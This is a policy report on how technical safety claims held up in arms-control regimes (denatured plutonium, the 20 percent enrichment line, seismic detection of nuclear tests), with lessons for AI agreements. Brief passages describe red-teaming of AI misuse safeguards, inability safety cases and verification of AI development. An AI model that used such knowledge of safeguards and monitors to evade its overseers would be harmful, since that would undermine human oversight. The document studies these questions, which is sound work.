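# The track record of technical safety claims behind arms control and dual-use regimes, and what it means for AI agreements

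## What a technical safety claim is and how to judge one afterwards

Treaties, export laws and inspection systems that limit weapons often depend on a statement by engineers or scientists about what a material or device can do. For example, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written in March 1946 by a board advising the US Secretary of State's Committee on Atomic Energy, said that uranium-235 and plutonium could be "denatured" by mixing them with another isotope of the same element. The denatured materials would "not readily lend themselves to the making of atomic explosives" but would still fuel a reactor, so the report proposed letting nations and private firms run reactors on them under light supervision.

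A technical safety claim is an assertion by engineers or scientists that officials use as the basis for a rule. The assertion is that nobody can misuse a material, device or system, that misuse would cost too much, or that somebody would notice it. The definition includes the rule because many mistaken assertions have had little consequence when no government relied on them. These rules belong to control regimes, which are the treaties, laws, export rules and inspections that limit a weapon or a dual-use technology (one with both peaceful and harmful uses).

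### Impossible, costly or detectable

The claims come in three common forms, and they differ in what it takes to refute them.

An impossibility claim rules out misuse. The 1946 board described its "safe" activities as "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons". A single counterexample would refute such a claim. The nearest equivalent in AI is what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls an inability safety case. The developer argues that a model lacks the capability to help with some severe harm, and offers the model's weak results on related test tasks as evidence.

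In one kind of safety claim, engineers concede that misuse is possible and estimate how much money, time, skill or danger it would involve. The "spent-fuel standard" for surplus weapons plutonium is an example. In 1994, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, proposed that disposal should leave this plutonium roughly as hard to acquire, process and use in weapons as the plutonium in used civilian reactor fuel. According to the National Academies' *Clarifying the Spent-Fuel Standard*, the fuel's bulk, composition and radiation are serious obstacles but not enough to make the material "self protecting", and the radiation barrier weakens as the fuel ages. Misuse therefore becomes easier over time, even without new technology.

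AI developers can also make claims about how much time and effort it takes to get around a safeguard. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a procedure in which testers try to get harmful answers out of a model with safeguards, and the developer plots the number of requests each tester fulfills against the time spent. The developer then adjusts the curves for other measures, such as banning accounts, and uses the adjusted curves to argue that expected harm stays below a stated threshold.

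A detection claim is a claim that inspectors or instruments will reveal misuse, which remains possible and may even be easy. Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot physically stop a government from taking plutonium out of a civilian plant. They measure, count and watch so that they notice the loss of a significant quantity in good time. A detection claim is therefore hard to assess without numbers for the size of the violation, the time to detection, the probability of detection and the rate of false alarms.

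### What the claims do in a control regime

Some claims draw the line between free and controlled goods. According to a summary by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, US export rules place encryption products in a controlled category if, among other conditions, their keys exceed 56 bits. Key length is appealing as a legal threshold largely because an official can read it off a specification sheet. But it is a proxy for a judgment about who can break which cipher.

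Other claims justify an exemption from a control. Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department publishes a control list that exempts encryption products on general retail sale if, among other conditions, the user cannot "easily" change the cryptographic function. How easy that is depends a good deal on the user. Similarly, IAEA safeguards on nuclear material end once the agency determines that the material is too diluted to be usable for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards.

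The remaining job is to make verification credible, so that governments will accept limits on themselves in exchange for limits on others. The IAEA says its inspections reassure states that others are keeping their commitments and deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Both effects depend on other governments believing the measurements work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, see the same need in any AI agreement and report that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) attributes the gap to the kind of evidence available, because trained experts can independently check a nuclear measurement against an objective standard, while AI has no comparable method for spotting harmful outcomes in advance.

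How much damage an error does depends on what the claim is used for. If a claim determines what a regime controls and is wrong, whatever it wrongly leaves out escapes control, usually with no second check. An error in a claim about verification does less damage, at least in principle, because inspectors may be able to compensate for it. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centers, can often substitute for missing technology. It could also make up for technology that works less well than its designers thought.

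### Threat models

To assess any of these claims, we need to know whom the safeguard has to withstand. A threat model is the assumed adversary, with the skills, resources, access and time that the designers assume it has. Engineers who write internet standards use the term in much the same sense. In *definitions?*, a mailing-list message on the subject, Cooley (2019) quotes the standards document RFC 3552, which defines a threat model by the capabilities an attacker can use.

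Encryption shows most clearly how much this matters, because the arithmetic is public. A cipher with a 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup> possible keys, about a trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. An attacker with no better method tries the keys one by one and on average finds the right one halfway through. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, estimated how long this would take attackers with different budgets. The table gives the estimated average time to find one key in late 1995, using the fastest hardware they considered at each budget.

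| Attacker | Budget | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hacker | $400 | 5 hours | 38 years |
| Small business | $10,000 | 12 minutes | 556 days |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| Big company | $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds |

On these figures, "a 56-bit key protects your data" was true in 1995 if the adversary was a hacker with a $400 circuit board, but false if it was an intelligence agency. The claim would also hold against fewer adversaries as computers improved. Blaze and colleagues assumed that the computing power available for a given sum doubles every 18 months, so the $10,000 attacker who needed a year and a half in 1995 would need less than a week ten years later. Computing power would double a little over thirteen times in twenty years, so they advised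 adding about 14 bits to any key that had to protect a secret for that long. This advice still assumed that no attacker would find a shortcut through the mathematics of the cipher, which they said cryptographers regard as a rash assumption.

The same thing happens with physical barriers, though less clearly. The National Academies panel rated the obstacles in plutonium-bearing waste against a government recovering its own material, thieves supplying another state, and thieves supplying a subnational group. It rated the difficulty of chemically separating the plutonium as a barrier of low importance against the government, which has the plants and the experience, and of high importance against the subnational group. It rated radiation as a low barrier to the government and only a moderate one to thieves, partly because some thieves might not care about the dose.

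With AI models, the biggest difference is access. Someone using a model through a company's website can only send it requests, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, whose learned parameters are public, can retrain it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that little infrastructure yet exists for testing models against retraining.

People who make safety claims often leave out the threat model. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* audits 24 security claims from 12 studies of encryption keys derived from biological material. It rates 14 unsupported, 10 partially supported and none fully supported, and a missing attacker model was one of the recurrent reasons. When an old claim has the same gap, anyone judging it later has to infer the adversary from the rule it supported. A treaty between governments implies that the adversary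 is a government that might cheat and has a national laboratory, so testing the claim only against amateurs would be too lenient. An exemption for household goods may call for a weaker adversary.

### Judging a claim afterwards

The biological-key audit assessed whether the evidence offered for each claim supported it. Judging a historical claim instead means checking how it turned out, and the outcome may not match the quality of the argument. Six questions apply to each case.

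- What exactly did the claimants assert? The 1946 board wrote "not readily"; Time magazine was soon describing "harmless" materials, although twelve Manhattan Project scientists stated through the State Department (1946) that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety. The verdict belongs to the claimants' own wording. If officials relied on a bolder version, that version needs a verdict of its own.
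- Who made the claim, and could anyone else check it? The 1946 board acknowledged that secrecy kept some of the relevant facts out of its report.
- What rule depended on it?
- What did later evidence show? This may come from experiments, field data, declassified files or an actual violation.
- How long did that evidence take to appear, counting from the claim?
- Who found it? If the claimants or the regulator did, the regime had some capacity to correct itself. If outsiders or an adversary did, it may not have.

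A claim can receive one of four verdicts. It *held* if later evidence is consistent with it as stated, against the adversary the rule was meant to address. It *held only in a narrower form* if it proved true for a weaker adversary, a shorter period or more careful conditions of use than originally claimed. It *failed* if someone did what the claim ruled out, or if measurements contradicted its numbers. It is *still disputed* if informed people disagree about what the evidence shows, or if the decisive evidence remains secret. Distinguishing a narrower form from failure takes judgment, since almost any failed claim becomes true with enough conditions attached. A claim counts as having held in a narrower form only if that form could still have supported the rule, and otherwise counts as having failed.

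These verdicts apply to the claim, not the regime. A treaty can collapse for political reasons even when its instruments work perfectly, and a rule based on a mistaken premise can still do some good.

Errors can also be optimistic or pessimistic. An optimistic error is a claim of more safety or better detection than later evidence supported, and a pessimistic error is a claim of less safety or worse detection. Pessimistic errors can do harm too, because governments may pass up an agreement they could have verified or restrict useful research for years.

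They are also harder to find. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a break-in shows a system is insecure, but no length of time without one shows it is secure, because the break-in may simply not have happened yet. Herley mentions using the same six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not prove the password safe. Experience can therefore refute the claim that a precaution is enough but never the claim that it is necessary, so new attacks justify adding precautions and nothing justifies removing them. In a historical record, "held" thus means only that a claim has held so far, and a needlessly strict rule can last indefinitely without anyone being able to show that it was needless.

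Herley's argument is about preventing bad outcomes and does not carry over neatly to detection claims. If experts say that no instrument can detect a certain kind of violation, somebody can prove them wrong by building one. Overly pessimistic claims about detection can therefore be corrected, but overly optimistic ones can go unnoticed, because inspectors who miss a violation will report that they found none. Tests in which one team tries to cheat and another tries to catch it are often the only way to expose such errors before a real violator does.

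### The choice of cases

This report examines six families of historical claims: denatured nuclear materials, the detection of underground nuclear tests, disabled bacteria for genetic engineering, tamper-indicating seals, encryption weakened for export, and cluster munitions with a claimed 1 percent failure rate. Each family has a written claim, a rule that relied on it, and enough published evidence to compare the two. The last requirement excludes claims whose tests remain classified, some of which may be the most important.

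The selection includes claims that held and claims that erred on the side of caution, because failures alone would not show what distinguishes claims that hold up from those that don't. Readers might also wrongly conclude from a list of failures that regimes should never rely on technical claims. A regime without any would have to rely on trust or on total prohibition.

Even so, the selection probably leans toward failure. Safeguards that fail publicly lead to hearings, court cases and journal articles, so researchers can find them easily, whereas a seal that works for twenty years leaves only a line in an inspection log. The share of failures among the six chosen families is therefore not an estimate of the share among all the technical claims governments have relied on.

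## Denatured plutonium and the 20 percent line for uranium

In 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed a way for the world to have nuclear power without nuclear weapons. The plan relied partly on denaturing nuclear fuel, which meant mixing in another isotope to make it unfit for weapons. Governments never adopted the plan, but the claim that fuel can be denatured survived in two forms. Some people in the nuclear industry still believe that plutonium from ordinary power reactors is unfit for weapons. Regulators around the world also apply lighter controls to uranium that contains less than 20 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

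### The plan of March 1946

The Acheson-Lilienthal report is named after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state whose committee commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the board of consultants. The other members were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and executives of Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell. The board worked on the report almost full time for seven weeks, toured Los Alamos and the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, and had unlimited access to secret information.

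*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) begins by concluding that no system of inspection could give reasonable security against diversion if nations promised not to build bombs but kept running reactors that produced plutonium. The reactors would be legal, so inspectors would have to work out what each government intended to do with the plutonium, and rivalry would give every government a reason to cheat.

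The board proposed an international Atomic Development Authority with a monopoly on the dangerous activities: mining and refining uranium, enriching it, producing plutonium and studying atomic explosives. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that would be a violation, and nobody would need to prove what the uranium was for.

If the authority had monopolized everything that used nuclear fuel in quantity, nations would have kept only radioactive tracers for medicine and research, and perhaps some very small reactors. Denaturing let the board add research reactors running on denatured fuel to the list of safe activities and, as a "more marginal" case, full-size power stations. Nations or private companies could run these under light supervision. The authority would make the denatured fuel in its own plants, which would also generate electricity. The board estimated that every kilowatt from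 a "safe" reactor would need about one kilowatt from a "dangerous" one, so roughly half of all nuclear power might be open to competition.

All this depended on what denaturing did to the material, and the board made the same claim for uranium-235 and plutonium. It went beyond the "not readily" wording and said that denaturing would make the material "unuseable by any methods we now know" for effective explosives unless somebody removed the denaturant. Removing it would take complex plants, though smaller than the wartime ones, and considerable engineering skill. Learning to use the material while it was still denatured would take "a very major scientific and technical effort", and the board doubted that anyone would succeed. A government that diverted the fuel from one large power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons from it.

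The board did acknowledge that developments "which do not appear to be in principle impossible" might change the situation, and it used denaturing as an example of why the line between safe and dangerous would need constant review. But the published report omitted how much denaturant the board had in mind and what evidence supported its confidence.

### The statement of April 9

The State Department made the report public on March 28, and denaturing quickly drew attention. Time called it the "heart & soul" of the plan and said only a handful of insiders knew how it worked. Major General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project and sat on Acheson's committee, then convened leading scientists from the project to discuss how much safety denaturing could provide. Twelve of them, including Hans Bethe, Glenn Seaborg and Arthur Compton, signed a statement qualifying the report. Two of the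 signers, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas of Monsanto, had helped write the report.

In the statement, which the State Department released on April 9, the scientists denied that the report had offered denaturing as a complete system of control. That was fair, since the board had also wanted an international monopoly on the dangerous stages. But the scientists weakened the board's claim, made in March, that no known method could make effective explosives from denatured material. They wrote that in some cases denaturing would "not completely preclude making atomic weapons", although it would make them much less effective. They added that the effect differed between materials, but didn't say which material was the problem.

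The two texts are just about compatible, because the March report referred only to "effective" explosives. But a government deciding what to license would care a great deal whether a weapon works badly or does not work at all.

The scientists also changed the timetable. They estimated that a government would need one to three years to build a plant for separating out the denaturant and to process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If it already had such a plant, the delay would shrink to some months. They wrote that it would be unwise to rely on denaturing for as much as a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plant existed.

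This condition matters more than the estimate because it makes the value of denaturing depend on whether inspectors can find a hidden enrichment plant. Finding such plants is still hard. In the foreword to Jones (2018), *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, describes undeclared installations as the "Achilles heel" of the agency's inspections. He writes that other governments had to rely heavily on intelligence in the case of Iran's Fordow enrichment plant.

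The estimate also covered only a government that removed the denaturant. It gave no figure for a government that left it in, and the later argument about plutonium has been almost entirely about that case.

The scientists still thought it "most probable" that denaturing would help the board's plan by widening the range of activities that an authority could license and making the controls more flexible. They said they could not estimate its value precisely until they had more technical data and more experience of peaceful nuclear power. Read on its own, the April statement is cautious, and most of it has held up.

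Hardly anyone outside the project could check either version. The twelve scientists blamed secrecy for public misunderstanding of denaturing. The government had a reason to keep information back, since Acheson's committee estimated that what was needed for international talks on the plan could shorten a capable country's five-year bomb program by as much as a year. But the secrecy also meant that other governments would have had to accept the central technical claim on the word of the only country with the bomb.

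Bernard Baruch took a revised version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, but the Soviet Union opposed it, and no international authority ever took over the world's uranium mines or enrichment plants. When nuclear power spread in the 1950s and 1960s, individual nations ran the reactors, and several also ran the dangerous stages, without the system of controls that the twelve scientists had said denaturing needed.

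### Plutonium from power reactors

The question came up again with ordinary power reactors. Even without deliberate denaturing, they produce plutonium with a larger share of plutonium-240, an isotope that weapon designers would rather avoid, than reactors run for weapons programs do. Specialists call plutonium from power reactors reactor-grade, plutonium from weapons programs weapon-grade, and plutonium in between fuel-grade. Companies that wanted to separate plutonium from used fuel and reuse it in reactors had a commercial reason to believe that it was useless for weapons.

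Jones, a defense analyst who wants a worldwide ban on this kind of recycling, says part of the industry has long held that belief. According to Jones, the belief has helped make reactor-grade plutonium readily available to countries without nuclear weapons.

US weapon designers had rejected the idea of denatured plutonium by the 1970s. *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium...* (Jones, 2013) quotes one of them, Robert Selden, who called the concept "fallacious" in 1976. In July 1977 the government declassified the main public evidence for this view, a successful 1962 test at the Nevada Test Site of a nuclear explosive containing reactor-grade plutonium. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed more about the test on June 27, 1994, in a wider release of nuclear secrets that *Chemical and Engineering News* covered in *New details on nuclear weapons program bared*.

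The fact sheet from this second disclosure, the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, reports that the test was meant to find out whether reactor-grade plutonium could be used as the explosive material, and confirmed that it could. Britain had supplied the plutonium under a 1958 defense agreement. The department gave only an upper limit for the yield, and it withheld the amount of plutonium and its isotopic composition because these details could help other countries build weapons. It said the United States had never put such plutonium in its arsenal because it is significantly more radioactive than weapons-grade plutonium, which complicates weapon design, manufacture and storage, and would have required expensive remote-handling plants to protect workers.

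The department said that the 1962 test, combined with the country's large database of other nuclear tests and its ability to predict results, showed that weapons can be made with reactor-grade plutonium. Jones complains that people arguing about the test almost always ignore this statement.

The dispute has mostly been about whether the plutonium was really reactor-grade. In 1962 the term covered a wider range of plutonium than it does now. According to Jones, the department acknowledged this but did not say which definition its announcement used. Jones lists several experts who concluded that the material was what the department would now call fuel-grade. They include John Carlson and colleagues at Australia's safeguards office and Bruno Pellaud, a former deputy director general of the IAEA, who called the American announcement misleading. If they are right, the test is weaker evidence about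 the plutonium that power companies produce.

The evidence on both sides is thin. Pellaud cited a private communication from someone he did not name. Jones's case for true reactor-grade plutonium is more detailed but circumstantial. J. Carson Mark, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos at the time of the test, said in 1993 that it used plutonium with the highest plutonium-240 content available. The United States had tried to produce such plutonium in its own reactors in the late 1950s and had fallen short of the target. Jones infers that it turned to Britain for plutonium those reactors could not supply, and shows from published papers that British fuel trials could have supplied it by mid-1962. Jones's account seems more plausible, but it relies on Mark's recollection three decades later.

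Jones also concedes that the plutonium in used fuel from today's power reactors is further from weapon-grade than anything he thinks the 1962 test involved, and that nobody is known to have tested it in a weapon. Outsiders have little evidence that denaturing does not work for that material beyond what the department says about its calculations. They also had to trust the government in 1946, when it said that denaturing worked.

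Alexander DeVolpi, a retired reactor physicist from Argonne National Laboratory, does not accept the official account. In a 2015 article, he argues that a material counts as usable only if a country can manufacture, test and field weapons made from it. By that standard, reactor-grade plutonium is still not a viable choice, because no nuclear-armed state has said that it has made warheads from anything less than weapon-grade material. DeVolpi also suspects that the test result was disappointing, because the government has published the yields of many other tests but not this one.

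The department's own explanation, that knowing the yield would help proliferators, is at least as likely, and the secrecy is consistent with either explanation. The argument about arsenals has a larger gap. Countries that could make weapon-grade plutonium did so because it was better, and their choice is weak evidence of what a country would do if it had only reactor-grade plutonium. Heinonen thinks that a state that lacks weapon-grade material and already owns reactor-grade plutonium may weigh its options differently. Jones's book describes plans by Sweden and Pakistan to use reactor-grade plutonium in their weapons programs. These plans don't show that the weapons would have worked well, but they are evidence against the idea that no military planner would consider using the material.

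The IAEA never based its rules on the isotopic barrier. With one narrow exception, its inspectors count all plutonium the same way, whether it is weapon-grade or reactor-grade. Heinonen recounts that some people proposed splitting the category, arguing that inspectors were wasting effort on material that posed no risk. The IAEA's staff consulted the states with nuclear weapons and then declined. Heinonen takes this as a tacit admission that reactor-grade plutonium can be used in weapons, and he wants any future treaty banning production of weapons material to cover all plutonium, whatever its isotopic make-up.

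The claim's failure did less damage than it might have because the inspectors did not rely on it. But under the board's plan, denaturing was supposed to give the world a year or more to respond after a government seized its reactor fuel. Without that delay, warning has to come from the inspectors, who monitor declared plutonium with measurements, cameras and seals. Even good inspection does not stop a government from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and keeping its stocks, as North Korea did about three years before it tested its first weapon.

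On the evidence, the plutonium half of the 1946 claim failed. Some doubt remains because the board never published the mixture it had in mind and the composition of the 1962 material is still secret. But the claim had to justify letting nations run plutonium-fueled power stations with "a minimum of reasonable supervision". DeVolpi, who still uses the word "denaturing" approvingly, does not defend that rule and says that reactor-grade plutonium needs the same safeguards and protection as weapon-grade. Only a much weaker claim survives, that reactor-grade plutonium is inconvenient to use in weapons. That inconvenience would not have justified light supervision of a government with its own laboratories, which was the adversary in 1946.

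The assurance about denaturing was too optimistic. The same weapons laboratories whose scientists had vouched for it produced contrary evidence after 16 years, but the evidence became public only after 31.

### How 20 percent became the legal line

Uranium is a better candidate for denaturing than plutonium. Natural uranium is less than 1 percent uranium-235 and nearly all uranium-238, which serves as the denaturant and which enrichment removes. Governments therefore have to decide how far uranium can be enriched before it is no longer safe to hand over.

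In 1954, the United States had to decide how enriched the uranium fuel it exported could be. President Eisenhower had offered to share nuclear technology with other countries in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, and American companies hoped to sell them research reactors. A White House directive said that the exported fuel should be "of less than weapons grade", but nobody had officially defined the term. *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) traces the limit to a memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission.

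Hafstad proposed treating uranium enriched up to 10 percent as safe in any amount. Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent would count as having no weapons significance only while a country's total holdings stayed below a cap, which fell as enrichment rose. Hafstad conceded that a country holding the maximum might in theory make a single small weapon, but thought doing so would "require the utmost ingenuity".

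The 20 percent figure was thus a compromise with the customer, and the physics of uranium does not change abruptly at that level. Reactors work better on more highly enriched fuel. Brown and Glaser conclude that Hafstad apparently went up to 20 percent to limit the loss of performance and the added expense, and relied on the cap to contain the extra risk.

The cap did not last, because Hafstad had misjudged the market. He assumed that most buyers would want very small reactors and could use fuel enriched to 10 percent or less. Many of them bought larger models instead and chose the maximum enrichment. The first fuel load for a single reactor of one popular type nearly used up a country's allowance, and countries building more than one facility, such as Germany and Japan, would soon have exceeded it.

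In 1958 the United States also dropped the 20 percent limit and began exporting weapon-grade uranium as reactor fuel, shipping almost 18 tons by 1978. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) reports that about forty non-nuclear countries received such fuel from the United States or the Soviet Union, and explains the exports as a way of winning allies. The 20 percent line therefore had little effect on what the superpowers exported for roughly two decades.

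India's 1974 nuclear test brought the limit back. In 1978, the US government started a program to convert research reactors to fuel below 20 percent. An IAEA-led international study reported in 1980 that 20 percent was "internationally recognized to be a fully adequate isotopic barrier". The same year, the IAEA's first safeguards glossary classed uranium of 20 percent or more as "direct-use" material and everything below it as "indirect-use" material, which a country would have to enrich further before making a weapon. Brown and Glaser found that nobody had reconsidered Hafstad's cap when the limit returned.

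The claim had become much stronger without any new public evidence. In 1954 a senior official had said that uranium enriched to just below 20 percent was acceptable in small amounts, and by 1980 governments were treating that enrichment level as an adequate barrier for any amount.

Several rules now include the stronger claim, that uranium enriched below 20 percent cannot be used directly in a weapon. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, a paper for the nuclear materials management profession, points out that such uranium never enters the highest physical security category, however much of it a site holds. The same paper notes that reports from US national laboratories describe its direct use in weapons as "impractical but not impossible". The IAEA's definition, by contrast, in effect treats direct use as impossible.

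Changing the numbers behind such rules is expensive. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that the IAEA schedules inspections around how much missing material would matter. Halving that amount would mean inspecting about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money, so member states treat any change as a political question. The US Department of Energy uses a lower figure than the IAEA for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.

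### The dispute over new reactor fuels

For decades the missing cap mattered little, because only research reactors used uranium just below the line, and only in small amounts. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to below 5 percent. But many of the smaller and more advanced reactors in development need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5 and 20 percent. Maize reported in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* (2025) that TerraPower's planned Natrium reactor would use fuel averaging 18.5 percent, and Oklo's Aurora would use 19.75 percent. Congress provided $2.7 billion in 2024 to start HALEU production.

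That June, *Science* published "The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium", by Scott Kemp of MIT and four other specialists, including Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists and Richard Garwin, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb. They argued that some uranium below the legal line is practical weapons material, and that countries with enough of it "would be only days away from a bomb". They asked Congress to direct the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the US weapons program, to commission a fresh review by US weapons experts. Because the NNSA's parent department was promoting the fuel, they also wanted an independent body to check the result. Until the review was done, they proposed a limit of 10 to 12 percent, close to the level that Hafstad had considered safe in any quantity.

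The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, replied in an open letter that September. It objected that the article ignored decades of effective safeguards. It said that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for more than sixty years with no evidence of attempted diversion, and that turning HALEU into a working weapon would be highly complex and, for some types of reactor fuel, impossible. It called the "days away" phrase inflammatory and unsupported. The society also opposed any American change to the limit without international agreement, and complained that the article asked for a review while prescribing its result.

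The sixty-year record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Brown and Glaser's history shows that weapon-grade fuel became standard in American-supplied research reactors after 1958 and that most existing ones switched to it, so many of the reactors did not run on HALEU for a large part of those sixty years. The record also comes from small reactors. In an exchange of letters printed in *Science* on January 31, 2025, Kemp, Lyman and Frank von Hippel pointed out that the inspection standards date from a time when only research reactors used HALEU, and that power reactors would hold far more of it.

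The society's argument about the fuel itself is stronger. Some of the new reactors use forms of fuel that would be harder to process than others, and a single percentage cannot reflect that difference. Its point about procedure also has some merit, although Kemp and colleagues answered that the United States worked out the original restrictions on its own and international standards followed.

By then the government had agreed to look into the matter. On January 2, 2025, Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, announced that the agency was finalizing plans to commission a report from the National Academies (Hruby 2025, *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*). She wrote that the risk depends on the type of reactor and on the enrichment, quantity and form of its fuel, which brought quantity back into the discussion after about seventy years. She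 also said that the NNSA had regularly evaluated the risks of HALEU with its laboratories, in reports that are largely classified.

Hruby's term was about to end, and two weeks after the announcement President Trump named Brandon Williams to lead the NNSA. Maize wrote that the nuclear industry was pushing back against the study. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, which von Hippel cofounded, nevertheless reported signs that the study would go ahead.

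As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of the report or of a decision to cancel it. One of the National Academies' 2026 webinars on nuclear power, *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, dealt with building safeguards into new reactors, but its description does not mention the NNSA's study. Lyman was still asking for an international review in November 2025, when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) published his article about a newly declassified document. The document showed that US officials had discussed this kind of uranium and the IAEA's safeguards nearly fifty years earlier.

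HALEU supply has gone ahead in the meantime. In May 2026, NNSA's *U.S. Secures Largest-Ever HALEU Shipment to Power American Nuclear Industry* (2026) announced the agency's largest HALEU shipment so far, from Japan, and called it "a huge nonproliferation win". In July, World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026) reported a third round of government allocations, to a small reactor for the US Air Force and a nuclear-powered mission to Mars.

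The NNSA's nonproliferation office now dilutes surplus weapons uranium to make HALEU for industry, according to NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026), and also helps companies design safeguards into their plants. Diluting weapons uranium reduces one danger, but it also makes the agency responsible for assessing the fuel's risks one of its suppliers. This is a good argument for the outside review that Kemp and colleagues wanted.

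The uranium half of the 1946 claim held only in a narrower form, because dilution works only if it goes far enough. Neither side in the HALEU dispute suggests that anyone could make a weapon from ordinary power-reactor fuel without enriching it further. That protection was enough to let many countries run their own power stations under inspection, much as the board had hoped. It still depends on the twelve scientists' condition of April 1946 that nobody has a hidden plant for removing the denaturant.

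Officials later relied on a bolder claim, that uranium enriched to just under 20 percent is safe in any quantity. That claim is still disputed, and most of the studies that might settle it are secret. If the critics are right, officials were too optimistic, in large part because they kept Hafstad's percentage after dropping the cap on quantity.

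## Detecting underground nuclear tests

Much of the evidence about reactor fuel is secret, but seismologists in other countries can record the waves that an underground nuclear test sends through the Earth. Since the 1950s, governments negotiating limits on testing have relied on claims about how small an explosion seismographs can detect and how accurately they can measure its size. The claims made in 1958 were too optimistic, and new measurements exposed the error within months. In the 1980s the US government was too pessimistic, and that error lasted more than a decade.

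### How seismographs detect and size an explosion

A monitoring network has to detect a tremor, work out whether a nuclear explosion caused it and, if a treaty limits the size of tests, estimate the yield. Yield is the energy released, measured in kilotons, or thousands of tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kilotons.

Detection is the easiest of these tasks. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment, reports that a group of seismometers in Norway recorded a quarter-kiloton Soviet explosion from 3,800 kilometers away. The signal was about 30 times as strong as the background noise.

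Identifying the cause of a tremor is harder than detecting it. Seismologists can dismiss more than 90 percent of tremors in the former Soviet Union as earthquakes because they start too deep or in an implausible place for a test. For the rest, they look at the shape of the waves. An explosion pushes outward on the rock in every direction, so the first motion at every station should be a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slide past each other, so some stations feel a push first and others feel a pull. Blasts at mines and quarries are harder to distinguish from tests because they are explosions too.

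To estimate the yield, seismologists measure the height of a particular wave on the recording and correct it for distance, which gives a magnitude. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale on which each whole unit means a wave ten times as large. They then convert magnitude to yield with a formula fitted to past explosions of known size:

M = A + B log Y + bias correction

M is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. A and B are constants, and the bias correction accounts for differences in geology between test sites. The US government classifies its values of A and B, but 0.8 is close to published estimates of B.

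Because the formula uses the logarithm of the yield, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. If analysts overestimate the magnitude by d, they overestimate the yield by a factor of 10<sup>d/B</sup>. With B at 0.8, an error of 0.3 multiplies the estimated yield by 2.4, and one of 0.4 multiplies it by 3.2. Even if B were as high as 1, the factors would be 2 and 2.5.

### The Geneva experts and the Rainier test

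From July 1 to August 21, 1958, scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva to discuss how to detect violations of a possible nuclear test ban. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for the CIA, says the Soviet delegates tended to make detection look easy while the Western delegates dwelt on the practical difficulties.

The experts agreed that pressure waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would together reveal explosions in the air down to about one kiloton. Underground explosions determined how many monitoring posts the system would need. The Western side first calculated that a worldwide system to detect one-kiloton explosions would need about 650 posts, while the Soviets proposed 100. The West then suggested designing for five kilotons, which by its criteria required 160 to 170 posts on land. The Soviets had wanted 130 but accepted the Western figure just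 before the conference ended.

The experts expected this system to identify at least 90 percent of tremors equivalent to five kilotons. Mostly this meant recognizing earthquakes from the direction of first motion at five or more stations, so that inspectors could concentrate on the remaining events. There might be as many as 100 inspections a year. The system would still detect a one-kiloton underground explosion but could rarely tell it from an earthquake. The experts concluded that the system was workable and would deter cheating. That fall, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all tests.

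The figures for underground explosions depended on a single American test, Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada in September 1957. Scoville recalls that the Rainier data persuaded the Soviets that explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. But one explosion could not show how much the signals varied between tests.

In October 1958 the United States set off more underground explosions in Nevada, in the Hardtack II series, and recorded them at more stations and greater distances. The peak signals were about 60 percent as strong as seismologists had predicted based on Rainier. Beyond 2,000 kilometers, the first motion was also weaker than expected compared with the rest of the signal. This weak first motion was a serious problem for a system that relied on its direction to rule out earthquakes.

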